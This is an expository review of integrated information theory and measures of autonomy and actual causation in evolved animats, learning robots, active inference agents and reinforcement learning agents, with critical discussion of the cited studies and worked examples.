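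The few successful robots with separate nodes compensated in their internal models, where the action and the controller state had a much larger joint influence on the prediction than in successful robots with connected nodes. Langer and Ay also count this joint influence as controller complexity, and conclude that successful learning requires an agent to combine information from different sources. The experiment supports that conclusion for this task, but a feedforward XOR gate also combines information from two inputs. Feedback between nodes therefore helped these learners greatly but wasn't strictly necessary.

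### Why integration fell again

In the successful learners with connected nodes, Φ_T rose during the first 400 steps and then dropped sharply. After 20,000 steps it was roughly 0.05 to 0.15, compared with 0.3 to 0.38 in the unsuccessful ones. Morphological computation was higher in the successful group (1.64 versus 1.5). Langer and Ay infer that a robot needs a complex controller while its model of the world is poor, and can rely more on its body once the model is accurate.

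They tested part of this explanation by letting robots with an ideal model update it for only part of the run, sometimes only the first 50 steps. They then multiplied Φ_T by measures of the information flowing into and out of the controller, to estimate how much the integration mattered for behaviour. The less time a robot had to sample the world, the higher this product was at the end. This supports the link between a poor model and a busy controller, but it doesn't show that the busy controller improves the model.

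The best learners finished with less integration than the worst, whereas fitter animats tended to have more in most of the evolution experiments. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. An animat has to keep remembering earlier sensor readings to catch blocks, but a robot can avoid walls mostly by reacting to them. In the 2024 journal version of *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay also stress that they study learning within one lifetime, not change across a population. Comparing finished agents would miss a temporary rise in integration during learning.

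With a success rate of 16.8 per cent, even the successful robots were stuck more than four-fifths of the time. It would be worth knowing whether integration falls in the same way in robots that master the track.

### Integration in a model of the world

In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) put a different kind of learner, an active inference agent, on the racetrack. Such an agent perceives, learns and chooses actions by trying to keep a quantity called free energy low. In this experiment, free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigned to what the agent then observed, so it is low when the agent predicts well.

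The agent's model represents the state of the world with internal variables. It specifies how these variables change after each action and which observations each combination of their values makes likely. The researchers used two, three or four binary variables and let each variable's next value depend on the current values of all of them. They trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps and took measurements every 1,000 steps. The main analysis used the second half of training, when the agents had had time to build their models.

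They calculated four measures of integration: their own Φ_T, the Φ of IIT 3.0, and the system phi and big Phi of IIT 4.0. Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integration, and the relationship was stronger in larger models. It was clearest for Φ_T with four variables, weaker for IIT 3.0's Φ, and weakest for the IIT 4.0 measures. They also compared IIT's state-dependent measures with how improbable the current observation was. The rank correlations were between 0 and about −0.3 for IIT 3.0's Φ, between 0 and −0.2 for big Phi, and around zero for system phi.

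System phi is the most important measure for identifying a complex, so this is weak support for the idea that better prediction creates one. Integration may not even be the important factor, since the total correlation among the model's observations, actions and internal variables tracked free energy about as well as Φ_T did. Total correlation can be high without any feedback, and a model whose internal variables are closely tied to its observations should predict better anyway. Langer and colleagues conclude that free energy seems to be related to information integration, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it.

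Predicting well also did little to help the agents avoid the walls. The table gives the rank correlation between free energy and success rate. A negative correlation means that better predictors were more successful.

| Internal variables | All agents | Without agents whose final success rate was below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate close to zero. An agent stuck against a wall probably receives monotonous input, which is easy to predict.

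The four measures were applied to the variables in an active inference agent's model. Unlike an animat's hidden elements, these variables stand for conditions in the world, and the agent only has probabilities for their values. A separate calculation updates those probabilities and chooses the action. High integration here means that the agent models the world as having parts that influence one another. The parts of whatever runs the model don't have to influence one another in the same way.

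The agents also did not learn the whole model themselves. When they had to learn all of it, they tended to settle into repeating a single turn, and their internal variables became independent of their observations. The researchers therefore sampled the part that links internal variables to observations and left the agents to learn the rest.

### Surprise in evolved animats

In *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) built on the block-catching experiment to look for a similar relationship in the networks of evolved animats. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is, and free energy is an upper limit on it. Over evolutionary time, the surprisal of the animats' observations fell as their fitness and integration generally rose. This resembles the active inference result, with the advantage that the researchers applied IIT's measures to the networks that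 actually steered the animats.

Within a trial, however, surprisal and the IIT measures fluctuated together. Learning can't explain this, because the gates were fixed. A change in sensor input can alter the network's state, and with it Φ, while also producing an unusual observation. A rise in Φ while an agent is active therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has become more integrated. Showing that would require comparing the same network states, or averages over many states, before and after learning.

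### Causal emergence in reinforcement learning

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied much larger networks. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network's connections to increase a reward. The six tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each task, they used two learning algorithms to train both a feedforward network and one with a recurrent block. They ran every combination ten times, for a million steps each time.

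Their measure, Φʳ, estimates causal emergence, meaning how much the whole system predicts about its own future that its parts do not. They recorded the activity of a layer of 64 units and calculated how well each unit's activity predicted every other unit's activity one step later. An algorithm then used these values to divide the layer in two where the links were weakest. The researchers averaged the activity in each half and calculated Φʳ from the two averages. Φʳ is the sum of what the whole predicts about the future of the individual halves and what it predicts about the future of the whole.

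Unlike IIT's phi, Φʳ is calculated from recorded activity without interventions, so it measures prediction, not causal constraint. The calculation also reduces 64 units to two averages and does not search for the subset with the highest value. The units of the feedforward layer have no connections among themselves, so their system phi as a group is zero. Their activity can still predict its own future because the agent's actions affect what the agent senses next. Φʳ can therefore detect a loop through the world that IIT would treat as outside the network.

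A score measured how closely the overall change in Φʳ during training matched the direction associated with higher reward, with 1 meaning complete agreement and −1 the exact opposite. The scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 in three tasks, 0.49 and 0.35 in two others, and −0.95 in the Minecraft-like game. Step-by-step changes had scores near zero in every task. The scores didn't differ significantly between feedforward and recurrent networks, or between Φʳ and standard measures such as entropy.

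Φʳ did better as an early predictor. From the first fifth of a run, it predicted the final reward more accurately than any single standard measure in all six tasks. It did worse than all the standard measures combined in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to those measures improved the prediction in three tasks, so it contains some useful information that they lack. However, Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

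A follow-up experiment shows that Φʳ can be high without learning. In *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference Agents*, Pae (2026) trained agents in a small grid world without rewards, mainly to predict what they would sense next. Each agent has a fast feedforward layer and a slow recurrent one. After training, Φʳ averaged 0.011 in the fast layer and 1.42 in the slow one. But in untrained agents with the same architecture, the slow layer averaged 2.98.

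The high value thus came from the recurrent wiring, and learning cut it by half. Learning also changed the value's composition. The whole's contribution to predicting its own future rose from −0.51 to 0.12 (the method allows negative values), while its contribution to predicting the parts fell from 3.41 to 1.22. Pae argues that this change in composition is the effect of learning, and that the total doesn't show it. The experiment used one small architecture, so it can't establish whether the results apply to recurrent networks in general. Still, any study that reports high integration in a trained network should also report the untrained value.

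### Whether learning can form a complex

No study has yet shown a complex forming as an agent learns. Langer and Ay decided in advance whether the two controller nodes could influence each other, so learning could change the strength of the connection but not create it. In the active inference experiment, the system analyzed was the set of variables in a model. The reinforcement learning studies used a measure that doesn't identify complexes.

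An agent may also learn much without changing its recurrent connections. In one experiment from *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) kept a recurrent network's connections fixed and trained only the part that reads predictions from it. The network's actions affected one of the signals it had to predict. When Ye disconnected the actions, prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8 per cent of its earlier level, compared with 57.2 per cent in a control whose "actions" were noise with matching statistics. Ye takes this as a sign that the system had implicitly learned which changes it caused. If so, it learned this without changing the connections that would determine whether the recurrent network contains a complex.

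A direct test is feasible with networks as small as the animats'. Researchers could start with four hidden elements with no connections among them, let a learning rule add or strengthen connections, and calculate system phi for every subset at regular intervals. A control group of networks rewarded at random would show how much integration the learning rule produces when there is nothing to learn.

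Researchers could also cut the connections between elements at different stages of learning. Langer and Ay's separated robots lacked these connections from the start, so it is unclear whether a robot that has already learned still needs them. If integration matters only during learning, cutting the connections after learning should do little harm.

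## Whether an agent's actions are caused from within

A complex may have its own borders without causing any of the agent's actions. For example, two hidden elements in an animat might copy each other while each motor copies a sensor. Under IIT 4.0, the hidden pair has a system phi of 2 ibits, but it has no effect on how the animat moves.

Juel and colleagues suggest defining an agent as an open physical system that has "stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" and can perform actions that causally originate within it. This definition would exclude the pair. The first condition requires more than a high phi, because the system itself has to maintain its border. No animat meets it, since the program fixes the wiring and nothing the animat does can repair or damage it. Juel and colleagues' experiment concerns only the second condition, the origin of actions.

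### Finding the cause of one motor state

IIT's usual measures cover everything that could have led to a mechanism's present state, but explaining an action requires knowing which part of what actually happened caused it. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) developed a method for finding this actual cause, and Juel and colleagues apply this method to animats.

The analyst takes two successive states of the network and picks out something to explain, such as the left motor being off. Every set of elements one step earlier, in the state it actually had, is a candidate cause. For a single element in state *y* and a candidate *x*, the causal strength is

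α = log₂( p(*x* | *y*) / p(*x*) ).

Here p(*x*) is the probability of *x* when all earlier states are equally likely, and p(*x* | *y*) is its probability once *y* is known. The candidate with the highest α is the actual cause. If a smaller set ties for the highest α with a larger one that contains it, the smaller set is the actual cause.

Two motors together can also have a cause. In that case α measures only what their joint state reveals about the past beyond what each motor's state reveals separately. The analyst divides the motors and the candidate cause into independent parts in every permitted way, and keeps the division that makes the least difference.

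Because the method includes IIT's exclusion rule, nothing can have more than one actual cause. If an AND gate is on, its cause is that both inputs were on, with an α of 2 bits. If an OR gate is on and both its inputs were on, each input alone has an α of 0.415 bits. Because the two values tie, *What Caused What?* treats the cause as one input or the other without determining which, whereas the best-known rival definitions count both. In an animat, one of these inputs could be a sensor and the other a hidden element, and the method then couldn't determine whether the action came from inside.

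### One move to the right

Juel and colleagues analyze a moment when an animat moves right, with its left motor off and its right motor on. S1 and S2 are its sensors, and A to D are its hidden elements.

| State at step 15 | Actual cause at step 14 | α (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left motor off | S2 on, D on | 1.415 |
| Right motor on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 |
| Left motor off and right motor on, taken together | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 |

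S2 and D have four possible joint states, so the baseline probability that both were on is 1/4. That probability rises to 2/3 given that the left motor is off, an increase by a factor of 8/3, and log₂(8/3) is 1.415. S2, B and C have eight possible joint states. Given that the right motor is on, the probability of the joint state that occurred rises only from 1/8 to 1/6, a factor of 4/3, and log₂(4/3) is 0.415.

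In a deterministic network, the actual cause of a single element's state usually guarantees that state. When it does, α depends only on how rare the state is, and rarer states have a higher α. These figures would then imply that the left motor is off after three in eight of all possible input states, and the right motor is on after six in eight. The higher figure therefore does not mean that S2 and D controlled their motor more reliably.

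S1 is connected to both motors but is not part of any of these causes. At step 32 the animat makes the same move, but now S1 being off is part of the cause. The wiring diagram is the same both times, so it can't show this difference.

Juel and colleagues estimate how much of an action comes from within by dividing each α equally among the elements in the cause. Here the hidden elements get half of the first value and two thirds of each of the others, which adds up to 1.26 of 2.245 bits, or 56 per cent. The equal division is a convention. S2 and D form a cause together, and the calculation does not show that each contributed half.

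A direct cause reaches back only one step, and D may have been on only because a sensor was on just before. The researchers therefore take every element in the table's causes (S2, B, C and D), find the actual causes of those elements' states at step 13, and continue backwards in the same way. They stop when only sensors remain or after 15 steps.

### Three groups of animats

Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations under each of three conditions from the 2014 block-catching experiment. The baseline condition was Task 1 from that experiment. The second condition used the same task but gave the animats only the left sensor. The third was the harder Task 3, which has four block sizes.

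By the end, 49 of the baseline populations and 48 of the harder-task populations had reached a fitness of 80 per cent, but only 11 of the one-sensor populations had. The main one-sensor results come from those 11. The table compares both groups with the baseline.

| Measure | One sensor | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of direct causes from hidden elements | Higher | Lower |
| Hidden elements' share of direct causes | Higher | Similar |
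| Number of elements in direct causes | Lower | Higher |
| Total strength of the causal chain | Higher | Higher |
| Hidden elements' share of the chain | Higher | Not higher |
| Length and variety of the chain | Higher | Higher |

Both groups had longer chains, as expected if their tasks require more memory. But only the one-sensor animats relied more on hidden elements relative to sensors. Juel and colleagues suggest that the harder task mainly requires the animat to use more context, so the direct causes of its actions are spread over more sensors and hidden elements.

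The one-sensor result warrants some caution, both because there were few populations and because removing a sensor itself raises the proportion of hidden elements among those that can influence a motor. In the baseline animats, four of the six such elements are hidden, compared with four of five in the one-sensor animats. If causes were picked at random from these elements, the hidden share would rise from 67 to 80 per cent even if the animats used their memory in the same way. The longer chains in the harder task are cleaner evidence, because those animats had the same sensors as the baseline group.

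Choosing the 11 fittest populations also affected every measure of the causal chain. Those populations are suitable for studying what success with one sensor involves, but less so for studying what evolution with one sensor usually produces.

These measures also don't fully match the definition. Juel and colleagues count a cause as internal if it lies in a hidden element, whether or not that element belongs to a complex. By this measure, both of the perfect animats in Albantakis's essay could act from within. An element with a self-loop can cause its own next state for many steps, producing a long internal chain without any feedback between elements. Only the first part of the definition could distinguish the two animats.

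### Whether causes of causes are causes

When we trace a chain of causes backwards, we assume that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first helps cause the third. Philosophers still dispute this, and Juel and colleagues leave the question open. The assumption can fail in a small network.

Suppose hidden element A copies a sensor, hidden element B takes the opposite state, and a motor turns on if A or B was on. The sensor is on, so A turns on, B turns off, and the motor turns on one step later. The actual cause of the motor being on is that A was on (α = 0.415 bits), and the actual cause of A being on is that the sensor was on (α = 1 bit). But if the sensor had been off, B would have turned on and the motor would still have turned on.

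The causal chain leads to a sensor reading that made no difference to the action. The same could happen with hidden elements, so a long or strong chain may contain links that were irrelevant to the action. Densely connected networks may have more backup routes to the same action, and the animats in both difficult conditions had denser connections among their hidden elements.

One remedy is to calculate α directly between states several steps apart, which in this example would correctly give the sensor an α of zero. But *What Caused What?* points out that this ignores what actually happened in between, so it can't settle every case where influence travels by several routes. For networks this small, researchers could compare the two methods to see how much of each chain remains when α is calculated directly.

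### Whether a deterministic network originates anything

The animats in this experiment were all deterministic, so each hidden element's state follows from earlier hidden states and sensor readings. Even a sound causal chain, if traced back far enough from an action, therefore leads to the sensors or to the network's state at the start of the trial. Stopping after 15 steps keeps the comparison manageable, but some chains then end at a hidden element whose own causes lie further back.

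Adding randomness would not help. In an example from *What Caused What?*, an element copies another but occasionally makes a mistake. When it copies correctly, the other element's state is the actual cause of its state, with an α of 0.848 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for an element that never makes mistakes. When it copies incorrectly, its state has no actual cause in the system. If an animat's motor misfired in this way, the resulting move would be uncaused, so it would hardly be a better candidate for the animat's own action.

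If "originate" means to start something that nothing earlier accounts for, neither kind of network originates its actions. In a weaker sense, an animat originates an action if the action depends on its internal state as well as its present sensor reading. Animats can do this, some more than others, but so can very simple devices, since one self-looping element is enough to make a device respond differently to the same reading.

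### An agent built from larger units

Another worry is that the action may belong to the network's smallest parts rather than to the agent. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, try to answer this with an animat that can be described at two scales. They start with the fittest animat from the hardest block-catching task. It has three hidden elements, A, B and C. They then replace each hidden element and motor with a group of 10 to 17 simple logic gates, which takes four short time steps to do what the original element did in one. Including the two sensors, the new network has 72 elements and behaves exactly as before.

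At the larger scale, the researchers treat each group as one unit whose state is that of its output gate at every fourth short step, and they ignore the other gates' states. Using IIT 3.0, they calculate a Φ of 0.032 for the 43 small elements in groups A, B and C, and a higher Φ for the same elements treated as three units.

The analysis uses the same cuts at both scales, so the increase doesn't come from hiding weak connections inside a unit. The least damaging cut severs one connection inside group B. At the small scale, it affects only the two gates that the connection joins. Over four steps, the damage spreads and also changes how A and C constrain B.

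By IIT's standard, the three-unit system is therefore more autonomous than the 43 elements that compose it. But the network was too large to search exhaustively, so some smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping could have a still higher Φ. The researchers also designed the groups and matched the pace of the world to the larger scale, so the example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that one would evolve.

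They then look for the cause of a move to the left.

| State | Actual cause among single gates | α (bits) | Actual cause among groups | α (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left motor on | Both inputs to its output gate on | 2.0 | S1 off, A off, C on | 1.30 |
| Right motor off | One input to its output gate off | 0.415 | A off | 0.25 |
| Both together | None | 0 | S1 off, A off, C on | 0.35 |

At the small scale, each motor's state has its own cause, but the combination of states that makes up the move has none, because the two output gates share no inputs. At the larger scale, the combination does have a cause. *A macro agent and its actions* concludes that the gates are enough to predict the move, but that only the larger scale causally explains why the animat moved left.

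This comparison changes both the scale and the number of steps traced back, from one short step in the small-scale analysis to four in the large-scale analysis. A small-scale analysis that also went back four steps might well find a joint cause, since both motor groups ultimately depend on some of the same sensors and hidden groups. The joint cause could therefore be missing because the small-scale analysis didn't go back far enough.

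The researchers' own backtracking supports the same conclusion. When they traced the move back through the individual gates, causal strength peaked at every fourth step, in the output gates of groups A, B and C. They present this as a way to discover useful groupings. It also shows that someone who studies only the gates can identify the most important ones.

### Whether grouping adds causation

Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, argue more generally against the view that only the smallest parts cause anything. They imagine a frog with two neurons, one for prey on the left and one for prey on the right. A large predator activates both neurons, and the frog escapes by jumping over it. Two simpler frogs sitting side by side, each able to detect prey on only one side, could escape the same predator by luck. Grasso and colleagues argue that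 we can't distinguish these cases by considering one neuron at a time. They say the single frog's two neurons together have a cause (the predator) and an effect (the escape).

Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, replies that this misdescribes reductionism. Its basic level includes both the parts and how they actually interact, so reductionists don't have to consider one part at a time. The interactions differ between one frog and two.

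This reply looks right, at least for logic gates. Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate both read A and B, where A is on and B is off, so the OR gate turns on and the AND gate stays off. Given the states of both gates, the probability that A was on and B was off is 1/2. Inferring A from the OR gate alone and B from the AND gate alone gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The joint state therefore has a cause of its own, with an α of log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits. If the gates had separate inputs, α would be zero. But the difference comes entirely from the wiring, which the reductionist has already listed. The calculation identifies a fact about how the parts interact that a description of each gate alone would leave out, but it doesn't reveal anything beyond the parts and their interactions.

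Sánchez-Cañizares himself thinks reductionism fails to explain why a system has one organisation rather than another. He proposes an Aristotelian "formal cause" at each level that selects what happens at the level below. Such a cause adds little to the explanation of an animat. A genetic algorithm selected the original wiring and researchers designed the larger version, but neither acts on the network while it runs.

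### A stricter demand

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, set a higher standard for an agent's control over its parts. Let *x* be the state of the parts, *v* the state of everything else, and *X* = *b*(*x*) a larger-scale state that depends only on *x*. Suppose that *X* seems to help determine what happens next. In slightly simplified form, their first lemma replaces *X* with *b*(*x*):

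next state = *p*(*x*, *v*, *X*) = *p*(*x*, *v*, *b*(*x*)) = *p*′(*x*, *v*).

Ohmura and colleagues conclude that the larger-scale state is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the parts without influencing them. They don't discuss the 72-element animat, but the lemma applies to it because the state of each group is the state of one of its gates at certain times.

A defender of IIT can accept the algebra but reject the conclusion. The lemma shows that the parts are enough to predict what happens, which *A macro agent and its actions* never denied. The lemma rules out large-scale causes only if a cause must be something one could change without changing the parts, a requirement that Ohmura and colleagues impose but IIT does not. So the dispute is largely about what should count as a cause, which further measurements on the animat would not resolve.

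Ohmura and colleagues' own model meets the stricter requirement by adding a second law. A string of symbols specifies an equation that the system's functions should satisfy, for example that applying two of them in either order gives the same result. The system's parts continually adjust to reduce the error in satisfying this equation. The second law changes the symbols, and each change gives the parts a new target and starts them adjusting toward it. Ohmura and colleagues identify this second law with the "I" that initiates an act.

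Whether the symbols are independent depends on what *x* includes, though. A physical system has to store them somewhere. If *x* includes that storage, the whole system again follows a single law, and the lemma applies to any larger-scale description of it. The search for an origin doesn't end with the second law either, because under that law the previous string and other earlier conditions determine each new string. A deterministic agent of this kind would have a more elaborate internal source of action than an animat, but its actions would still have earlier causes.

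## Other definitions and measures of autonomy

Researchers in artificial life, neuroscience and biology have defined autonomy without using IIT. Most of their definitions depend on whether a system determines its own states or keeps itself in existence, not on whether its parts form a unified whole. Under these definitions, the two animats in Albantakis's essay therefore tend to be classified the same way.

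### How much of its own future a system determines

For Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, an autonomous system determines its own states and is not under outside control. Their first measure is

*A*ₘ = I(*V* at *t* : *V* at *t*−1 | *E* at *t*−1, …, *t*−*m*).

*V* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and I is shared information in bits. *A*ₘ is therefore how much information the system's previous state gives about its present state when the environment's last *m* states are already known.

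This works if the system cannot affect its environment. If it fully controls its environment, knowing *E* already gives away part of what the system did, so Bertschinger and colleagues leave *E* out:

*A*∗ = I(*V* at *t* : *V* at *t*−1).

An animat falls between these cases, because its moves change what its sensors register next, but the block keeps falling whatever the animat does. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that when a system and its environment affect each other, observation can't settle which of them produced a correlation. They define a version of their measure based on interventions, for cases where the researcher knows how the two interact. This version still has trouble when an effect depends on a combination of system and environment, because neither is responsible for it alone.

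A pair of elements that copy each other and a pair that each copy themselves both have an *A*∗ of 2 bits if all their states are equally common. Intervening doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because the measure treats each pair as one system and never compares it with its parts. The essay's two animats both have some autonomy by this standard too, if their sensors represent the environment. Each network's next state depends on more than the sensor reading, so *A*₁ is positive.

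The result depends heavily on *m*. Suppose a sensor turns on and off at random, A copies the sensor, and B copies A. With *m* = 1, B's state is still unpredictable from the sensor, so this feedforward chain has 1 bit of autonomy. With *m* = 2, the sensor's history determines both elements and the autonomy is zero, because the original bit was only a memory of an earlier input. Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in a short report also titled *Autonomy*. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history *A*ₘ may capture only random noise in the system's elements. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

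*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposes a related measure, G-autonomy, that uses regression. A variable has high G-autonomy if adding its own past to the past of external variables improves predictions of its future. In Seth's simulation of predation, evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy.

G-autonomy can give the opposite result from IIT for the two toy pairs. Suppose the elements occasionally make copying errors, so their states vary. In the self-copying pair, only an element's own past helps predict its future, so its G-autonomy is positive. In the other pair, A's next state depends on B. Once B's past is known, A's own past adds nothing to the prediction, so A's G-autonomy is zero. The reversal disappears if the analyst treats each pair as a single system, but the measure gives no reason to do that.

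A linear regression can also miss dependence that *A*ₘ detects. If an element turns on when either it or a random sensor was on, but not both, neither one alone predicts the element's next state, although together they determine it.

### Individuals that carry information forward

Three of the four people behind *A*ₘ later helped turn it into a definition of biological individuals. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They want to be able to find individuals without looking for membranes or reproduction, so that an ant colony or a microbial mat could qualify. They define three quantities, where a prime marks the next time step:

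organismal individuality = I(*V*′ : *V*)

colonial individuality = I(*V*′ : *V* | *E*)

environmental determination = I(*V*′ : *E* | *V*).

The first two measures are *A*∗ and *A*₁ under new names. The table gives their values, in bits, for a single on-off element in four situations.

| What the element does | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental | What predicts its next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
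| Copies itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | The element alone |
| Copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | The environment alone |
| Copies an environment that stays the same throughout each trial but differs between trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | Either one |
| Turns on if exactly one of itself and a random environment was on | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only the two together |

The third row is a problem for the organismal measure, which gives the top score to an element that passively copies an unchanging environment. The element scores this high because its own past predicts its future as well as the environment does. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this kind of shared information as adaptation. In their two-unit simulation, organismal individuality is high and the other two quantities are low when the system is strongly linked to an environment that has memory.

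Both toy pairs again score 2 bits on the organismal and colonial measures. These measures also can't find a border around either animat, because adding elements to the system never lowers their values. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding exact borders would require a penalty for size. They also allow individuality to come in degrees and at several nested levels, so a group of hidden elements, the whole animat and a population of animats could all be individuals. IIT's exclusion rule would not allow individuals to overlap in this way.

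*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* attributes a stricter rule to Krakauer and colleagues: a set is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts and adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. This rule would have to measure prediction by something other than the raw number of bits, because that number cannot fall as the set grows.

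### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. An observer who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Albantakis points out that a Markov Brain's sensors and motors form a Markov blanket, so both of the essay's animats have one. An animat whose hidden elements had no connections to one another would also have one, because the blanket requires only that signals between the hidden elements and the world pass through the sensors and motors.

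The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives blankets a larger role in his free energy principle, which aims to explain how adaptive systems resist decay. Albantakis explains that Friston's formalism requires a system that organises itself and whose states recur with stable frequencies over the long run. A Markov Brain doesn't organise itself and is optimised only through evolution, so neither animat has the kind of blanket Friston requires. She leaves open whether his principle could meaningfully apply to a network with a fixed TPM.

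### Comparing the measures on evolved agents

In 2021 Albantakis tested many of these measures on the same set of agents. She evolved Markov Brains to follow a path with 45-degree turns, each marked by a symbol for left or right. Each agent gains fitness for every location it visits on the path, loses 0.25 for every step off it, and gets a bonus for finishing early. It has up to four hidden elements and only deterministic gates.

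In the simplest condition, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the other two, the program assigned the meanings at random in each trial, so an agent could benefit from working out what a symbol meant and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each condition and analysed only the final agents that completed every path.

| Condition | Turn symbols | Meaning of the symbols | Generations | Agents that completed every path | Average hidden elements in those agents |
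|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No association to learn | 2 | Fixed | 50,000 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Two-symbol association | 2 | Random in each trial | 150,000 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Four-symbol association | 4 | Random in each trial | 150,000 | 16 | 3.4 |

All 97 successful agents had at least one hidden element that fed back into itself. In some, that was the only feedback, while in others hidden elements also influenced one another. Both types of wiring appeared in all three conditions, so the study gives many examples of the contrast in the essay.

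| Measure | Result among the successful agents |
|---|---|
| *A*₄, from recorded activity | About 0 bits with no association to learn and 1 bit in the other conditions, with little variation within each |
| *A*∗, from recorded activity | A different average in each condition, with the highest values in networks with feedback between elements |
| Information flow from the sensors into the network | Little difference between conditions and no clear relationship with Φ |
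| *A*₄, from interventions | Higher in the association conditions, with wide variation within conditions |
| Φ of the main complex (IIT 3.0) | Zero without feedback between elements, and strongly dependent on the wiring |
| Hidden elements' share of the direct causes of motor states | Wide variation within every condition and no correlation with the other autonomy measures |

The version of *A*₄ based on recorded activity mainly tracked the demands of the task. Its 1 bit probably represents the remembered meaning of a symbol. The four symbols probably didn't require more memory because no successful agent in that condition used both of the sensors that encode them, and two of the 16 used neither.

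The information shared by sensors and motors depends only on behaviour, so two agents with the same inputs and outputs always have the same value. It was lowest in the two-symbol condition, as expected if those agents relied more on memory. The number of different state transitions during the task also varied with the condition.

Φ, the intervention-based *A*₄ and the hidden elements' share of causes differed among agents that performed equally well in the same condition. So did a simple structural measure, the size of the largest group of elements that can all reach one another through the wiring. This size correlated at 0.80 with the summed mechanism-level phi of the whole network.

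Intervening also changed the results for dynamical complexity, which Albantakis measured by how hard a network's activity was to compress. When she put the networks into every possible state and held their sensors fixed, the conditions ranked in the reverse of their order in the recorded activity, with the two-symbol agents highest. She infers that these agents, and those in the four-symbol condition, were capable of more complex dynamics than they showed during the task.

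Some of the differences between conditions may have other causes, because the agents with associations to learn evolved for three times as long and were tested ten times as often per generation. The correlations can also be misleading because they combine all three conditions. For example, the observed *A*₄ has a correlation of 0.85 with *A*∗ but hardly varies within a condition, so most of that correlation must come from differences between conditions.

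Albantakis sorts the measures into three aspects of autonomy. Self-determination is how far a system determines its own states, closure is whether it forms an entity separate from its environment, and agency is how far its internal mechanisms determine its actions. An agent can score high on one aspect and low on another. In one of her examples, the hidden elements contribute heavily to causing the agent's actions, but Φ is zero and the intervention-based *A*₄ is low.

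She concludes that autonomy depends on how a system does what it does, so two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. The experiment supports the narrower claim that causal measures detect differences in wiring that some observational measures miss. The zeros for Φ follow from its definition, so they aren't evidence that agents without feedback between elements lack autonomy. The successful agents also didn't necessarily behave alike, because some may have completed the paths without learning what the symbols meant, which would have taken extra steps.

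Albantakis concedes that causal measures are harder to use in practice because they require a system's full transition probability matrix. She also leaves metabolism and self-maintenance out of the comparison because her networks don't change during their lifetimes.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Many biologists and philosophers consider self-maintenance the core of autonomy. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this view in their theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces itself. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) starts from that theory, and Moreno later wrote a book on biological autonomy with Matteo Mossio.

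*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the tradition's most explicit conditions for being an agent. The system must define its own identity as an individual, actively modulate its interaction with its environment, and do so according to its own norms. A gas in a container fails the first condition because the container sets its limits. A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second because, although it benefits by its own norms, the mother is acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor fails the third because, although the person is the source of the movement, it serves no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food to feed its metabolism meets all three conditions.

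They express the second condition with three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = F(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = G(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = H(*S*).

In the first two, the system's state *S* and the environment's state *E* continually affect each other. In the third, the system sometimes changes *p*, one of the conditions that govern this interaction. Someone who dives off a cliff changes *p* by jumping, after which gravity mostly determines the motion. Barandiaran and colleagues use this case to argue against purely statistical measures of influence, since the recorded motion of a diver would differ only briefly from that of someone who fell.

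The argument for the first condition is that if an observer assigns a system's identity, the observer is another agent whose own identity needs explaining. Some systems must define themselves to avoid an endless regress. The third condition rests on the fact that a living system has to keep acting to stay in existence, so some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself.

Neither of the essay's animats meets these conditions, since an animat that misses every block still finishes all its trials intact. Failure lowers its chance of being copied into the next generation, but the experimenters wrote that rule. Feedback between hidden elements doesn't change whether an animat meets the conditions.

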